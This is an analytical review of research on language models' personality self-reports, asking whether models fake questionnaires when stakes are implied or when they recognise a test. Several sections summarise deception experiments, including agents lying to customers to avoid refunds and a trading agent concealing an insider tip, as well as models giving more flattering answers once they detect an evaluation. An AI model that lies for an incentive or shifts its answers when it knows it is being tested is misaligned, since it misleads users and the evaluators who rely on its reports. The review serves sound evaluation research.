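The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 2.5 on the Dark Triad, three traits that most people disapprove of: Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate others for personal gain), narcissism (grandiosity with a sense of entitlement) and psychopathy (impulsiveness with a lack of empathy). Lower scores make a model look better.

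The questions came from TRAIT, a personality test for language models. Lee, Lim and colleagues built it from 71 statements in questionnaires for people (*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, 2024). They had GPT-4 expand these into 1,600 more specific descriptions and set each description in five everyday situations. This gave 8,000 multiple-choice questions, about 1,000 for each of eight traits. Each question has four options, two typical of someone high on the trait and two of someone low on it.

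One extraversion question, reprinted in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), asks how to approach Giana to rekindle a conversation. Striding over with a big smile and a high five counts as high extraversion, and quietly joining her counts as low.

The person who wants to talk to Giana is a user asking for advice. Lee and colleagues chose this format because they doubted that a model's statements about itself match how it acts in real situations. The format is less suited to measuring self-presentation, because a model that advised someone to take credit for a coworker's idea would get a point for Machiavellianism without describing itself as manipulative. Popa and colleagues call their baseline "self-assessment", and a prompt about being evaluated may well lead a model to treat each answer as a statement about itself. Even so, some of the shifts they found could be changes in the advice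 a model gives.

### Four situations and a baseline

Each model answered the questions under a baseline prompt that promised privacy, and again under four prompts that described an evaluation.

| Condition | Situation in the prompt | What would presumably help |
|---|---|---|
| Fake-good, job | Selection for a post at a leading psychological treatment center | Seeming caring and trustworthy |
| Fake-good, court | A judicial review of readiness to return to society | Seeming stable and reliable |
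| Fake-bad, job | Selection of a senior leader whose decisions will hurt employees | Seeming tough |
| Fake-bad, court | A forensic evaluation that could lead to punishment or to treatment | Seeming impaired |

None of the four prompts tells the model how to answer. The model has to work out for itself which answers would help.

A model's score on a trait is the percentage of questions on which it chooses a high-trait option. For each condition *c*, the researchers subtract the baseline score:

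$$\Delta_c = \text{Score}_c - \text{Score}_{\text{baseline}}.$$

Because the traits are undesirable, a negative change score means the model looks better. The sign convention for the instructed shift is the opposite.

Suppose a model chooses a high-trait option on 300 of 1,000 questions at baseline and on 260 under the treatment-center prompt. Its change score is −4 percentage points. That figure doesn't show how many answers changed, since changes in opposite directions cancel. The score would be the same if 60 answers went from high to low and 20 from low to high, or if 240 went from high to low and 200 from low to high.

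McNemar's test distinguishes these cases. It uses only the questions on which the answer changed level, and calculates how often a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 20 would happen less than once in 10,000 tries, so the prompt almost certainly had an effect. A split at least as uneven as 240 to 200 would happen about 6 percent of the time, which is weak evidence of an effect, although the change score is the same.

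The researchers also report how one-sided the changes were. Their formula simplifies to

$$Q = \frac{n_{\text{up}} - n_{\text{down}}}{n_{\text{up}} + n_{\text{down}} + 1},$$

where the two counts are the answers that moved up and down. It gives −0.49 for the 60–20 split and −0.09 for the 240–200 split. A large value does not imply a large shift. If only eight answers changed, six down and two up, *Q* would be −0.44, but the score would have fallen by just 0.4 points. This matters for psychopathy, where many models started close to zero.

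The test also treats the 1,000 questions as independent, although they come in families of five that share a description. For narcissism, Lee and colleagues found that models gave answers of the same level to all five questions in 61.2 percent of families. If answers within a family also change together, the test will count some small shifts as significant when they are not, but this does not affect large shifts.

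### What an implied motive did

Most models scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism under the fake-good prompts. The drop was most consistent for the job at the treatment center. The court prompt generally produced smaller reductions, and a few scores stayed the same or rose slightly.

All seven models lowered their psychopathy scores for the treatment-center job, though those that started near zero could not drop much. Mistral Large 3's score started relatively high and dropped substantially under both fake-good prompts. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma 3 scored slightly higher on psychopathy under the court prompt, which is hard to explain as an attempt to impress a judge.

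With the fake-bad prompts, most models scored higher on Machiavellianism and narcissism for the leadership job, but the court results varied more. Psychopathy scores rose in some models and barely changed or fell in many others. Popa and colleagues point out that these prompts are ambiguous, since a model could infer that it should exaggerate bad traits or that it should avoid showing them.

The misleadingly named leadership job is the most informative of the four conditions because it separates two tendencies that usually go together. An applicant who seems ruthless would look bad to most people but possibly good to this employer. A model with a strong desirability bias should therefore resist looking manipulative, while a model that fits its answers to the situation should look more manipulative. Most models looked more manipulative, which suggests that their answers under the treatment-center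 prompt could also have come from fitting the situation.

That evidence isn't decisive, because a model could have both tendencies. The response to the fake-bad prompts was weaker and less consistent, which one would expect if a pull towards admired traits partly offset the pull of the job, but also if the prompts were vaguer.

### What an order added

To find out why the fake-bad prompts had worked less well, Popa and colleagues wrote more explicit versions. In the new job prompt, they told the model to project a "ruthless strategic profile" and show a calculated readiness to harm employees. In the new court prompt, they told it to simulate severe deficits so that it would appear seriously impaired.

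The effects were far larger. With the job prompt, Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points in most models. Psychopathy rose less uniformly, but still by a great deal in several models. The court prompt produced smaller but still substantial increases.

This rules out inability as an explanation for the modest effects of the implied motive. The models could give dark answers, but mostly did not do so until instructed. The result also supports the compliance objection. If an order changes a model's answers much more than a situation that gives it a reason to change them, the size of an instructed shift is a poor guide to what the model would do in that situation.

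Lee and colleagues had already found that direct requests work well on this test. They told four older chat models to be high on a trait and described the trait. On average, the models chose the high-trait options about 87 percent of the time for Machiavellianism, 85 percent for narcissism, and 80 percent for psychopathy. Lee and colleagues suspect that safety training lowered the psychopathy figure.

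GPT-4.1's scores are hard to interpret, particularly under the court order, because it left out between 37.4 and 61.1 percent of answers. At the higher rate, 389 of 1,000 answers remain. If 90 percent of those were high-trait answers, the model would score 90 despite giving high-trait answers to only 35 percent of the questions. Grok 4.3 left out between 7.5 and 20.9 percent under the court order, and Qwen 2.5 left out 12 percent on psychopathy. The other models rarely left out more than 3 percent.

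### Gaps in the comparison

The researchers did not test an explicit order to look good, so they compared a motive with an order only in the undesirable direction. A study of desirability bias needs that comparison in the desirable direction. The rises of more than 70 points can't substitute for it, because those scores must have started below 30, and no prompt could have lowered them by as much as 30 points.

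The explicit job prompt adds an order, but it also makes two other changes. It uses the word "ruthless", which comes close to naming Machiavellianism, so the model no longer has to work out which traits would help. It also drops the statement that the answers will determine the candidate's suitability. Because all three changes were made at once, the study can't show how much each contributed.

Popa and colleagues found larger effects in the job version than in the court version, and they argue from this that models respond to the social setting as well as to explicit instructions. But the two prompts also give different instructions. A model told to be ruthless for the job should give Machiavellian answers, whereas one told to seem mentally impaired in court has no obvious reason to, since manipulating people takes planning and self-control. Instruction-following alone would therefore predict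 the larger effect in the job version.

Each condition also used a single wording, and the paraphrase tests by Lee and colleagues that the researchers cite in its defense offer only limited support. Rewording the Dark Triad questions changed 16.8 percent of answers, and answers were inconsistent across three instruction templates 28.1 percent of the time. However, most of the models tested were small, and changes in opposite directions may have left the overall scores about the same. A new wording would almost certainly not eliminate a 70-point rise, but it might eliminate a drop of a few points under an implied motive.

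In their conclusion, Popa and colleagues interpret the shifts as models adapting their answers to incentives, expectations and social cues, not as intentional impression management. This reading is sensible, and it gives up much of what the word "faking" suggests, since impression management in people is deliberate by definition. Without the intention, the shifts show only that a model answers differently when the prompt describes a different situation.

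### When a description works as an instruction

The court prompts tell the model that it is undergoing a psychological evaluation as part of a judicial review, which is false of any language model. The model can hardly answer sensibly except by speaking as a person awaiting release from custody, so the description may work as a tacit instruction to play a part.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, raise this problem for research on deception. Chatbots rarely deceive in their default character, so researchers often place them in a fictional scenario that encourages lying. They argue that it is unclear whether the model is then trying to mislead someone or has taken the scenario as a request to write a deceptive character.

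In one of the researchers' examples, the model plays a secret service agent who has covered up a security breach and must answer the president's questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a scene in which it snapped to attention and described its own calm face before assuring the president that all was well. These stage directions suggest that it was writing fiction. When the researchers told the model after prompts like this that it could stop role-playing, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again.

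Other prompts seem to change what a model takes to be true. When the researchers wrote in the system prompt that Gemini was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that role play, a changed belief and a deliberate attempt to mislead are hard to tell apart.

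Suppose the treatment-center prompt lowers a model's Machiavellianism score from 25 to 15. The default assistant may be faking its answers to get the job, or the model may be playing an applicant who fakes them. The model may also be playing the sort of person who applies to work with psychiatric patients, who is kinder than average, and answering truthfully for that person. In that last case, nobody is faking, not even the character. The leadership prompt is ambiguous in the same way, since an executive hired to cut staff may really be tougher than most people.

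Multiple-choice answers are only letters, so they can't contain clues like Gemini's stage directions. Researchers could let the model explain some of its choices, but separating the role from the stakes would be more informative. One prompt would describe someone who already works at the treatment center and is filling in an anonymous survey. Another would describe the same person applying for the job. If the scores fell equally in both conditions, the role would explain the drop, rather than the wish to be hired.

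*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) makes a broader version of the argument. It compares research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers would reject, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Recordings of a chimpanzee named Nim later showed that his trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. The paper argues that many scheming experiments similarly steer models towards the misconduct they report. Deciding whether a model schemed or followed instructions then requires a theory of how models choose between goals, and the experimenters have not stated one.

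One proposed control is to test whether the behavior also occurs under a harmless cover story. A model that wavers between shutting down and finishing its task sounds sinister, but it may waver in the same way when told to recommend one dessert and informed that another is better. A self-report study could use a similar control by describing a job that suits people who like working early in the morning, a preference that is neither admirable nor shameful. If the model described itself as an early riser as readily as it described itself as kind, its answers would show a tendency to fit the job rather than a specific tendency to look good.

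The results of Popa and colleagues matter despite the role-play argument. Human applicants also play the part of the ideal employee, and psychologists call this impression management because the applicants want the job. A role described in a company's hidden prompt could also mislead users if it changed a chatbot's answers without any order to do so. But Summerfield and colleagues compare a role-playing model to an actor, whose behavior as a gangster on stage does not predict the actor's behavior elsewhere. Similarly, if describing one role shifts a model's answers, that is weak evidence about how the model presents itself in an ordinary conversation.

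### Lying for a goal and lying on request

Two recent experiments on deception separate a motive from an order more carefully. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer service agents. It counted only cases where the company owed the customer something, such as a refund to a credit card, and the model had correctly said so when asked beforehand. One prompt gave the model a business reason to withhold the remedy but did not mention lying. Another ordered it to deny the customer's claim and invent an explanation.

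With customers who were inclined to distrust the agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 9 percent of conversations when it had only the incentive and in 88 percent when it had the order. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rates were 53 percent and 86 percent. A researcher who tested only the order would conclude that the two models were about equally dishonest, and would miss that DeepSeek lied more than five times as often as Gemini when neither was told to. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not lie to these customers under either prompt.

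The incentive also came with instructions, however. In the refund cases, the prompt gave the agent the objective of avoiding a cash refund "by any means available to you in the conversation", which ordered a result but left the method open. The prompt with the order also gave the model a new role and examples of convincing lies, so the jump from 9 to 88 percent reflects more than the order.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, added these ingredients in steps. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B played a trading system called Alpha that had profited from an inside tip. A manager then asked about the tip, and the experiment measured how strongly the model favored the concealing answer over the truthful one. The simplest prompt gave only the role. The next added the objective of keeping the gains and a rule that a truthful report would forfeit them. The last also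 supplied the tactic of attributing the trade to public analysis and leaving out the source.

Adding the tactic to the role and objective raised the preference for concealment by about 48 percentage points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. When the models could reason before answering, the increases were about 36 and 29 points. Shkolnikov did not preregister this experiment and settled some of the analysis rules after data collection had begun, but the increases are still too large to ignore.

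A self-report study could use the same steps. The first prompt would say that the respondent is applying for a job. The second would add that the respondent wants the job and that the employer will read the answers. The third would add an instruction to choose whichever answers look best. Comparing the answers to the second and third prompts would isolate the effect of the instruction, which the prompts of Popa and colleagues cannot do. Furnham's fake-good instruction, which the Okada study used, belongs in the third prompt because it tells the respondent what to do, not just what there is to gain.

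Another of the trading experiments varied whether the manager already knew about the tip. When the manager did not know, support for concealment was 33 points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen, but these gaps fell to 8 points and 1 point when the questions were worded negatively. A self-report study could similarly test whether the reader matters by stating in the prompt that the employer already has a full record of the applicant's behavior. If the model still gave flattering answers, it would probably not be trying to mislead the employer, since the answers could no longer fool anyone.

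The trading experiments also give some support to the role-play argument. Telling Alpha to maximize returns made the models favor concealment more, even when concealment would lose the money. The models seem to have responded more to the kind of character the prompt described than to what that character stood to gain. This finding is exploratory, and checks showed that the models did not reliably track which answer would cost money.

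These percentages don't carry over to personality questionnaires. The prompt states the facts about the refund and the inside tip, so a researcher can tell when an answer is false, but there is no such record of a model's Machiavellianism. Developers also train models to be honest with users, but probably do much less to discourage mildly flattering self-descriptions. A motive alone might therefore bring out a larger share of the self-flattery a model is capable of than it did of the lying, and the gap between motive and order could be much smaller for questionnaires. Measuring that gap would require the explicit fake-good condition that Popa and colleagues left out.

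## Models that can tell they are taking a personality test

A single statement such as "Worry about things" gives a model little sign that it is taking a personality test, but twenty such statements in a row make it fairly obvious. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, used this difference to look for desirability bias. They neither told any model to look good nor described a job or court case that would give it a reason to.

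### From one statement to twenty

The researchers gave eight models a Big Five questionnaire of 100 statements, each rated from 1 to 5. They put 1 to 20 statements in each prompt and started a new chat for every batch, so a model never saw its answers to earlier batches. They used instructions much like those for people, but also asked the model to reply with exactly one number per statement.

GPT-4 shifted the most. When the batch size went from 1 to 20, its scores on extraversion, openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness rose by about 0.75 points, or 1.22 standard deviations of human scores. A rise of that size would move an average person above about 89 percent of people. Its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02, a drop of 1.10 standard deviations.

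That is larger than the average rise on any Big Five trait in people told to fake (0.47 to 0.93). Salecha and colleagues divided by the spread of human scores, so a model's uniform answers can't inflate the figure, as they can in the Okada study. The comparison with people is still only rough, because people remember the statements they have already rated, so the one-statement condition has no human counterpart.

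All eight models moved towards the desirable end. This table compares batches of 10 with single statements.

| Model | Average shift in points | In human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.12 | 0.18 |

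Within each family, the larger or newer model shifted more. The paper dates the experiments to the second half of 2023, but some must have run later, because the Claude 3 versions it lists are dated February 2024. All of these models are now several generations old.

### Signs of recognition

The researchers tested whether the models could recognize a personality survey by showing them a few statements and asking where the statements came from. Given five randomly chosen statements, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time. PaLM 2 did so 55 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 45 percent.

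Models that recognized the survey more often tended to shift more, but the relationship is loose. GPT-3.5 recognized the survey less often than PaLM 2, yet shifted more. Also, a model that can name a test when asked may not recognize it while filling it in.

Better evidence comes from a condition in which the prompt told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five personality survey. Even when it saw only one statement, its scores moved towards the desirable end about as far as they did with five unlabeled statements. Prompt length and interactions between the statements cannot easily explain this result, because the label adds very little text and no statements.

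Recognition may also depend on the character a model plays. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), AI characters answering a series of test scenarios often remarked that someone was evaluating them. A character whose description made it wary of exploitation was the most vocal. Each character answered each scenario only once, in one long conversation, so this is only an illustration.

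### What remains of the compliance objection

The simplest compliance objection, that the model was only following an instruction to make a good impression, does not apply here because neither the one-statement nor the twenty-statement version gave that instruction. A model that only does what its prompt asks has no reason to rate "Get chores done right away" higher when it appears with 19 other statements.

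A subtler objection is that a batch of personality statements could contain demand characteristics, cues to what the experimenter expects, like those Orne's volunteers picked up in the laboratory. A model might have learned from its training text that people who take such tests describe themselves favorably, and then continued that pattern.

This objection is much weaker than the original one, because desirability bias in people also depends on cues that they are being judged. A model that inflates its self-description whenever it notices a test, without being told to, shows desirability bias, although the bias may be limited to tests.

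The harder problem is whether the answers are inflated at all. Write $D_1$ and $D_{20}$ for a trait score from batches of 1 and 20, and $T$ again for the score that fits the model's behavior. Then

$$D_{20} - D_1 = (D_{20} - T) - (D_1 - T).$$

Unlike the instructed shift, this difference is a change in bias, but it doesn't show which of the two scores is biased. Suppose a model scores 3.2 on conscientiousness when given one statement at a time and 4.0 when given twenty at once. If its behavior fits a 3.2, the batch inflated its score by 0.8 points. If its behavior fits a 4.0, the batch score is accurate and the single-statement score is too low.

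### Hedging, and agreeing with opposites

With one statement per prompt, GPT-4 scored near 3, the midpoint of the scale, on most traits. It may have given neutral answers when it had little context and more definite ones when it had more. If so, any model with a socially desirable profile would shift towards the desirable end as context increased, whether or not it was trying to look good.

A trait score near 3 does not necessarily come from cautious answers, however. A model that rates everything 3 gets a score of 3, but so does one that gives a 4 both to doing chores right away and to leaving work unfinished, because the second statement counts against the trait. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate the two cases. If $f$ is the average rating of statements that count towards the trait and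 $r$ the average rating of those that count against it, then on a 1-to-5 scale

$$\text{trait} = 3 + \frac{f - r}{2}, \qquad \text{response bias} = \frac{f + r}{2} - 3.$$

The model that gives both statements a 4 has a trait score of 3 and a response bias of 1. If its ratings change to 5 and 2 in a larger batch, its trait score rises to 4.5 and its response bias halves. It looks much more conscientious, but the main change may be that its two ratings no longer contradict each other.

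Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-statement Big Five questionnaire to 56 models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, presenting each statement in a new chat. The models' trait scores clustered near the midpoint. Response bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent between people. The commercial models showed less response bias than the open ones, but still more than the average person.

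So single-statement scores near the midpoint are common, and contradictory ratings are a likely cause. Salecha and colleagues published their transcripts, so anyone could apply the two formulas to GPT-4's answers and check whether it was hedging or agreeing with opposite statements.

Meyer and colleagues also argue that their result is not due to social desirability, which would appear in the trait scores and not in the response bias. They are right about the response bias, but their percentages describe how models differ from one another, so a tendency to give flattering answers that all 56 models shared would not count towards either percentage.

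None of the checks by Salecha and colleagues rules out hedging. Even the label's effect is ambiguous, because telling a model what a statement is for might make it more willing to give a definite answer. A better test would assign the model an unattractive character, such as a very disorganized accountant. The character's conscientiousness score should fall as the batch grows if larger batches only reduce hedging, but rise if they make the model flatter itself.

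### A growing tendency to agree

A model might also agree more readily with any statement when it sees many at once. To test this, Salecha and colleagues rewrote the questionnaire in two ways. When every statement counted towards its trait, GPT-4's average shift was 0.76 points, close to the 0.81 they reported for the original. When every statement counted against its trait, usually through a negation, the shift dropped to 0.37.

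By a rough calculation, extra agreement could account for about a quarter of the shift in the first version. Suppose it adds *a* points to the shift in the first version and subtracts *a* points in the second, while everything else contributes *s* points to both. Then *s* + *a* = 0.76 and *s* − *a* = 0.37, so *s* is about 0.57 and *a* about 0.20.

Even that may be too much, because the original questionnaire mixes both kinds of statement. Its shift should therefore fall between those of the other two versions, but it matched the larger one. Language models also handle negation unreliably, and a model that misread some negated statements would show a smaller shift in the reversed version even if it had no tendency to agree. Either way, Salecha and colleagues are justified in concluding that agreement does not explain the whole effect.

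### Answers that fit together

A model rating a batch of statements can see its earlier ratings and may try to stay consistent with them. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, measured this influence by giving seven models 120 statements, either separately or in one continuing conversation. In one test, they repeated the questionnaire with the answer options in three different orders. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer all three times to 45 percent of the statements when it saw them separately, and to 91 percent when it could see its earlier answers.

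They also falsified the record so that every earlier answer was "neither accurate nor inaccurate". The models normally chose that option two or three times in 120. With the false record, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo chose it 30 to 35 times, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose it every time.

Consistency could therefore turn a slight bias toward flattering answers into a strong one. If a model's first two answers are mildly flattering, it may answer the rest of the batch to match. This could explain why the bias grows with the size of the batch, but not why the first answers are flattering.

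The best evidence against this account is that GPT-4's scores still moved when it was given a single labeled statement, with no earlier answers to match. The order of the statements also made little difference, though answers chosen to match earlier ones might be expected to depend on which statement came first. Consistency could still explain some of the further shift between 5 and 20 statements. Paraphrasing the statements did not reduce the shift, so it is unlikely that GPT-4 was reciting memorized answers to familiar wording.

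### Positive about everyone

A model might give positive answers about anybody, in which case its flattering self-ratings would have little to do with the model itself. *Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) found an example of this in three small chat models. Each model wrote messages from imaginary users with particular traits, such as "friendly and lazy", and then chose "warm" or "cold" as its impression of the writer. Slightly fewer than half of the messages were based on descriptions of warm people.

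When the user asked "What is your impression of me?", the models answered "warm" 96 to 100 percent of the time. When the question was about the unnamed author of a text, the figure fell to between 21 and 68 percent. This difference looks more like politeness to the user than a high opinion of people in general. Of the three versions without chat training, one was about evenly split when the user asked about themselves, and the other two were almost always positive.

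These models have at most 8 billion parameters and were not rating themselves, so the result shows only that a strong positive lean can occur without any self-presentation. Such a lean also doesn't explain a shift, because if GPT-4 were equally positive in every prompt, the positivity would raise $D_1$ and $D_{20}$ by the same amount and cancel out of the difference.

Positivity could explain the shift only if it grew with the number of statements presented together. Asking GPT-4 to rate an invented colleague on 1 statement at a time and then 20 at a time would have tested this.

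### A learned idea of how an assistant answers

Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the researchers, suspects that training on human feedback is involved. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), he said that nobody had trained the models to answer personality surveys in this way. He guesses that the survey activates behavior that was rewarded in other settings. On this account, recognizing the test brings out more of the default assistant persona, which describes itself as diligent and calm.

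Plisiecki and colleagues gave each item in a separate context and still found warmer self-descriptions after chat training, with an average rise of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect therefore did not require a recognizable test. If GPT-4's training had a similar effect, its single-statement scores already included some of the flattery, and the difference between batch sizes would miss that part.

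They also found that larger chat models tended to claim less distress (correlation with size −0.42), although size made little difference before chat training (+0.11). This resembles the larger shifts Salecha and colleagues saw in larger models, but both patterns still need a planned test.

Extraversion could help separate an assistant's manner from a general tendency towards traits people admire. People admire sociability, but an assistant has no particular need to enjoy parties. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports Big Five questionnaire scores, on a 1-to-5 scale, from models that were not told to make a good impression.

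| Trait | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

GPT-5 looks better than the average person on four traits and about average on extraversion. This pattern fits a learned assistant character better than a drive to look good on every trait. But GPT-4's extraversion rose with batch size in 2023, so the older model may have behaved differently.

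A learned character can be the source of a desirability bias, whereas hedging is an alternative to that bias as an explanation. If training taught a model to describe itself as more diligent than it is, the model has a desirability bias that came from its training.

### Health questionnaires

*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) applied the same idea to questionnaires that doctors use. In April 2025, O'Malley tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1, telling each to imagine being "a random member of the public". The models completed questionnaires on anxiety (GAD-7), depression (PHQ-9), alcohol use (AUDIT) and general lifestyle (FANTASTIC), seeing either one item per prompt or the whole questionnaire at once. O'Malley collected 100 complete sets of answers for each combination.

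In 14 of the 16 model-questionnaire pairings, the model gave significantly more desirable answers when it saw the whole questionnaire. Both exceptions involved alcohol. GPT-4o's score barely changed, and GPT-4o mini reported more drinking, its score rising from 2.5 to 5.2. The effect sizes for the 14 shifts ranged from 1.0 to 8.6, but O'Malley warns that the largest ones partly reflect how little each model's answers varied between runs.

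The table gives the range of the models' average scores, next to published averages for people.

| Questionnaire | One item at a time | Whole questionnaire | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0 to 21, higher is worse) | 13.0–15.8 | 7.6–10.1 | about 3 |
| Depression (0 to 27, higher is worse) | 13.5–17.5 | 5.6–11.2 | about 3 |
| Alcohol, o1 models (higher is worse) | 11.7–13.1 | 7.2–10.3 | 3.8 |
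| Alcohol, GPT-4o models (higher is worse) | 2.5–3.0 | 2.7–5.2 | 3.8 |
| Lifestyle (up to 100, higher is better) | 59.6–64.4 | 70.8–75.2 | 73.9 |

O'Malley includes the human averages only for orientation, since they come from particular populations and the prompt did not specify an age or sex. But they suggest a different reading of his result. The models were playing a random member of the public, and all 14 desirable shifts brought their scores closer to the public's average. Even when the models saw the whole questionnaire, the person they played was more anxious and depressed than most people. If the published averages are roughly right, the single-item answers were less accurate, and recognizing the questionnaire may have helped the models recall how people usually score.

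Middling answers could explain part of this. The depression questionnaire has nine items scored from 0 to 3, so a respondent who averages 1.5 gets 13.5, almost exactly what GPT-4o and o1 scored on single items. Middling answers are neutral on a personality scale but suggest illness on a symptom scale. O'Malley points out that this explanation doesn't fit the alcohol scores, where the GPT-4o models answered near the bottom of the scale even on single items.

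He also acknowledges that a full questionnaire is longer and may prompt a more clinical style of answer. He still thinks the simplest explanation is that models recognize the evaluation, mainly because a label alone had shifted GPT-4's personality scores. This is a reasonable account of what triggers the shift, but it does not establish that the shifted answers are too flattering.

### Mixed results in later models

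Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Takes the Couch*, compared giving newer models a questionnaire one question per turn with giving it to them all at once. They addressed ChatGPT (in GPT-5-class versions), Grok 4 and Gemini 3 as psychotherapy clients and asked them to answer as honestly as possible. The results differed considerably between companies.

| Model | Anxiety score, one question per turn | Anxiety score, whole questionnaire |
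|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Extended Thinking | 12 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, Standard | 7 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 7 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast Beta | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 15 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 7 | 16 |

ChatGPT and Grok often identified the complete questionnaires and gave answers near the healthy end. Gemini often kept reporting severe symptoms after identifying them. It may have taken its role as a therapy client more seriously, and a client is supposed to have symptoms. The honesty instruction and the role make this a different experiment from Salecha and colleagues', but Gemini's scores are still a clear counterexample to any general rule that models give more desirable answers once they recognize a test.

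ChatGPT's drop to 0 is much larger than any in O'Malley's data, and 0 is too low to be a typical human score, so a more accurate picture of the average person can't explain it. The assistant could be flattering itself, or it could have dropped the client role and be denying that it has anxiety at all, and that denial may be true.

*Beyond Self-Reports* (2025) gave models invented personalities and compared their self-ratings with ratings by other AI agents acting as observers. The two sets of ratings differed consistently, especially on agreeableness, and presenting all 50 items at once instead of one at a time hardly changed the gap. If recognizing the test had made only the self-ratings more flattering, the gap should have changed. But the observers' ratings could have shifted in the same direction, which would have hidden the effect. An assigned personality may also leave a model less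 room to improve its image.

None of these later studies repeats the original comparison, which used a Big Five questionnaire, no assigned role and batches of 1 to 20 statements. Repeating it on current models would take little compute. Reporting the ratings separately for statements that count towards a trait and statements that count against it would show whether larger batches make the model describe itself more favourably or only more consistently.

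## Self-reports set beside behaviour

Researchers can't tell from a questionnaire alone whether its answers are inflated, so they need something to compare them with. The obvious choice is behaviour, which is easier to observe in a language model than in a person. A researcher can put a model in the same situation a hundred times, each time in a new chat with no memory of the others, and count how often it does what it claims to do.

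### Personas that change the answers

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared self-reports with behaviour in 12 chat models, from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters up to GPT-4o. The models filled in a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, the ability to control oneself and stick to goals. They also did four tasks adapted from experiments on people.

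| Task | What the model does | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards pay and bad cards cost | How many it turns |
| Social bias | Pairs names typical of two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad" | How lopsided the pairing is |
| Honesty | Answers factual questions and states its confidence twice | Whether confidence matches accuracy, and whether it stays the same |
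| Sycophancy | Answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's contrary opinion | Whether it switches |

In people, some traits correlate with some of these behaviors. For example, people with good self-regulation tend to take fewer risks. In the models, only about 24 percent of the correlations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the same direction as in people, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

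The researchers then told the models to adopt an agreeable persona and repeated the questionnaire and the sycophancy task. They calculated how well each score predicted whether the prompt had contained the persona. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the prompt contained it by about 52 (a coefficient of 3.95, $e^{3.95} \approx 52$), while the same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03. Other wordings of the persona gave similar results, although at least one had a small, statistically significant effect on sycophancy. A persona with strong self-regulation also changed the self-reports but had no detectable effect on risk-taking.

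The contrast between self-reports and behaviour is probably somewhat exaggerated. A persona prompt and a questionnaire use much the same vocabulary, while a moral dilemma doesn't mention agreeableness. An agreeable person may also hold firm on a matter of conscience. Personas can affect behaviour too, as they did when Serapio-García and colleagues had models write social media posts. But on these tasks the persona mostly changed how the models described themselves.

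In Han and colleagues' study, a persona prompt changed models' self-reports but not their behaviour. A self-report that changes on instruction is therefore weak evidence that a model tends to behave as it describes. The implications for self-flattery are less clear, because flattery would also change the description without changing the behaviour. A model that constantly flattered itself and a model that merely obeyed the persona prompt could both produce this result. Since the prompt asked for the change, obedience is enough to explain it.

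### Asking about the task itself

Even in people, broad traits predict particular acts poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether the type of questionnaire explained the poor match between models' self-reports and their behaviour. They used questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which concern a specific act in a specific setting and predict people's behaviour much better, with a correlation of about 0.47. For example, they asked models whether they intended to flip cards carefully in a particular card game, rather than whether they were cautious.

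Eleven models did the same four kinds of task. The questionnaire and the task were sometimes in the same conversation and sometimes in separate ones. Each model completed about 54 runs with different settings, and the correlations below show whether the runs with the strongest claims also had the matching behavior. The last column shows how well a model's behavior in one arrangement predicted its behavior in the other.

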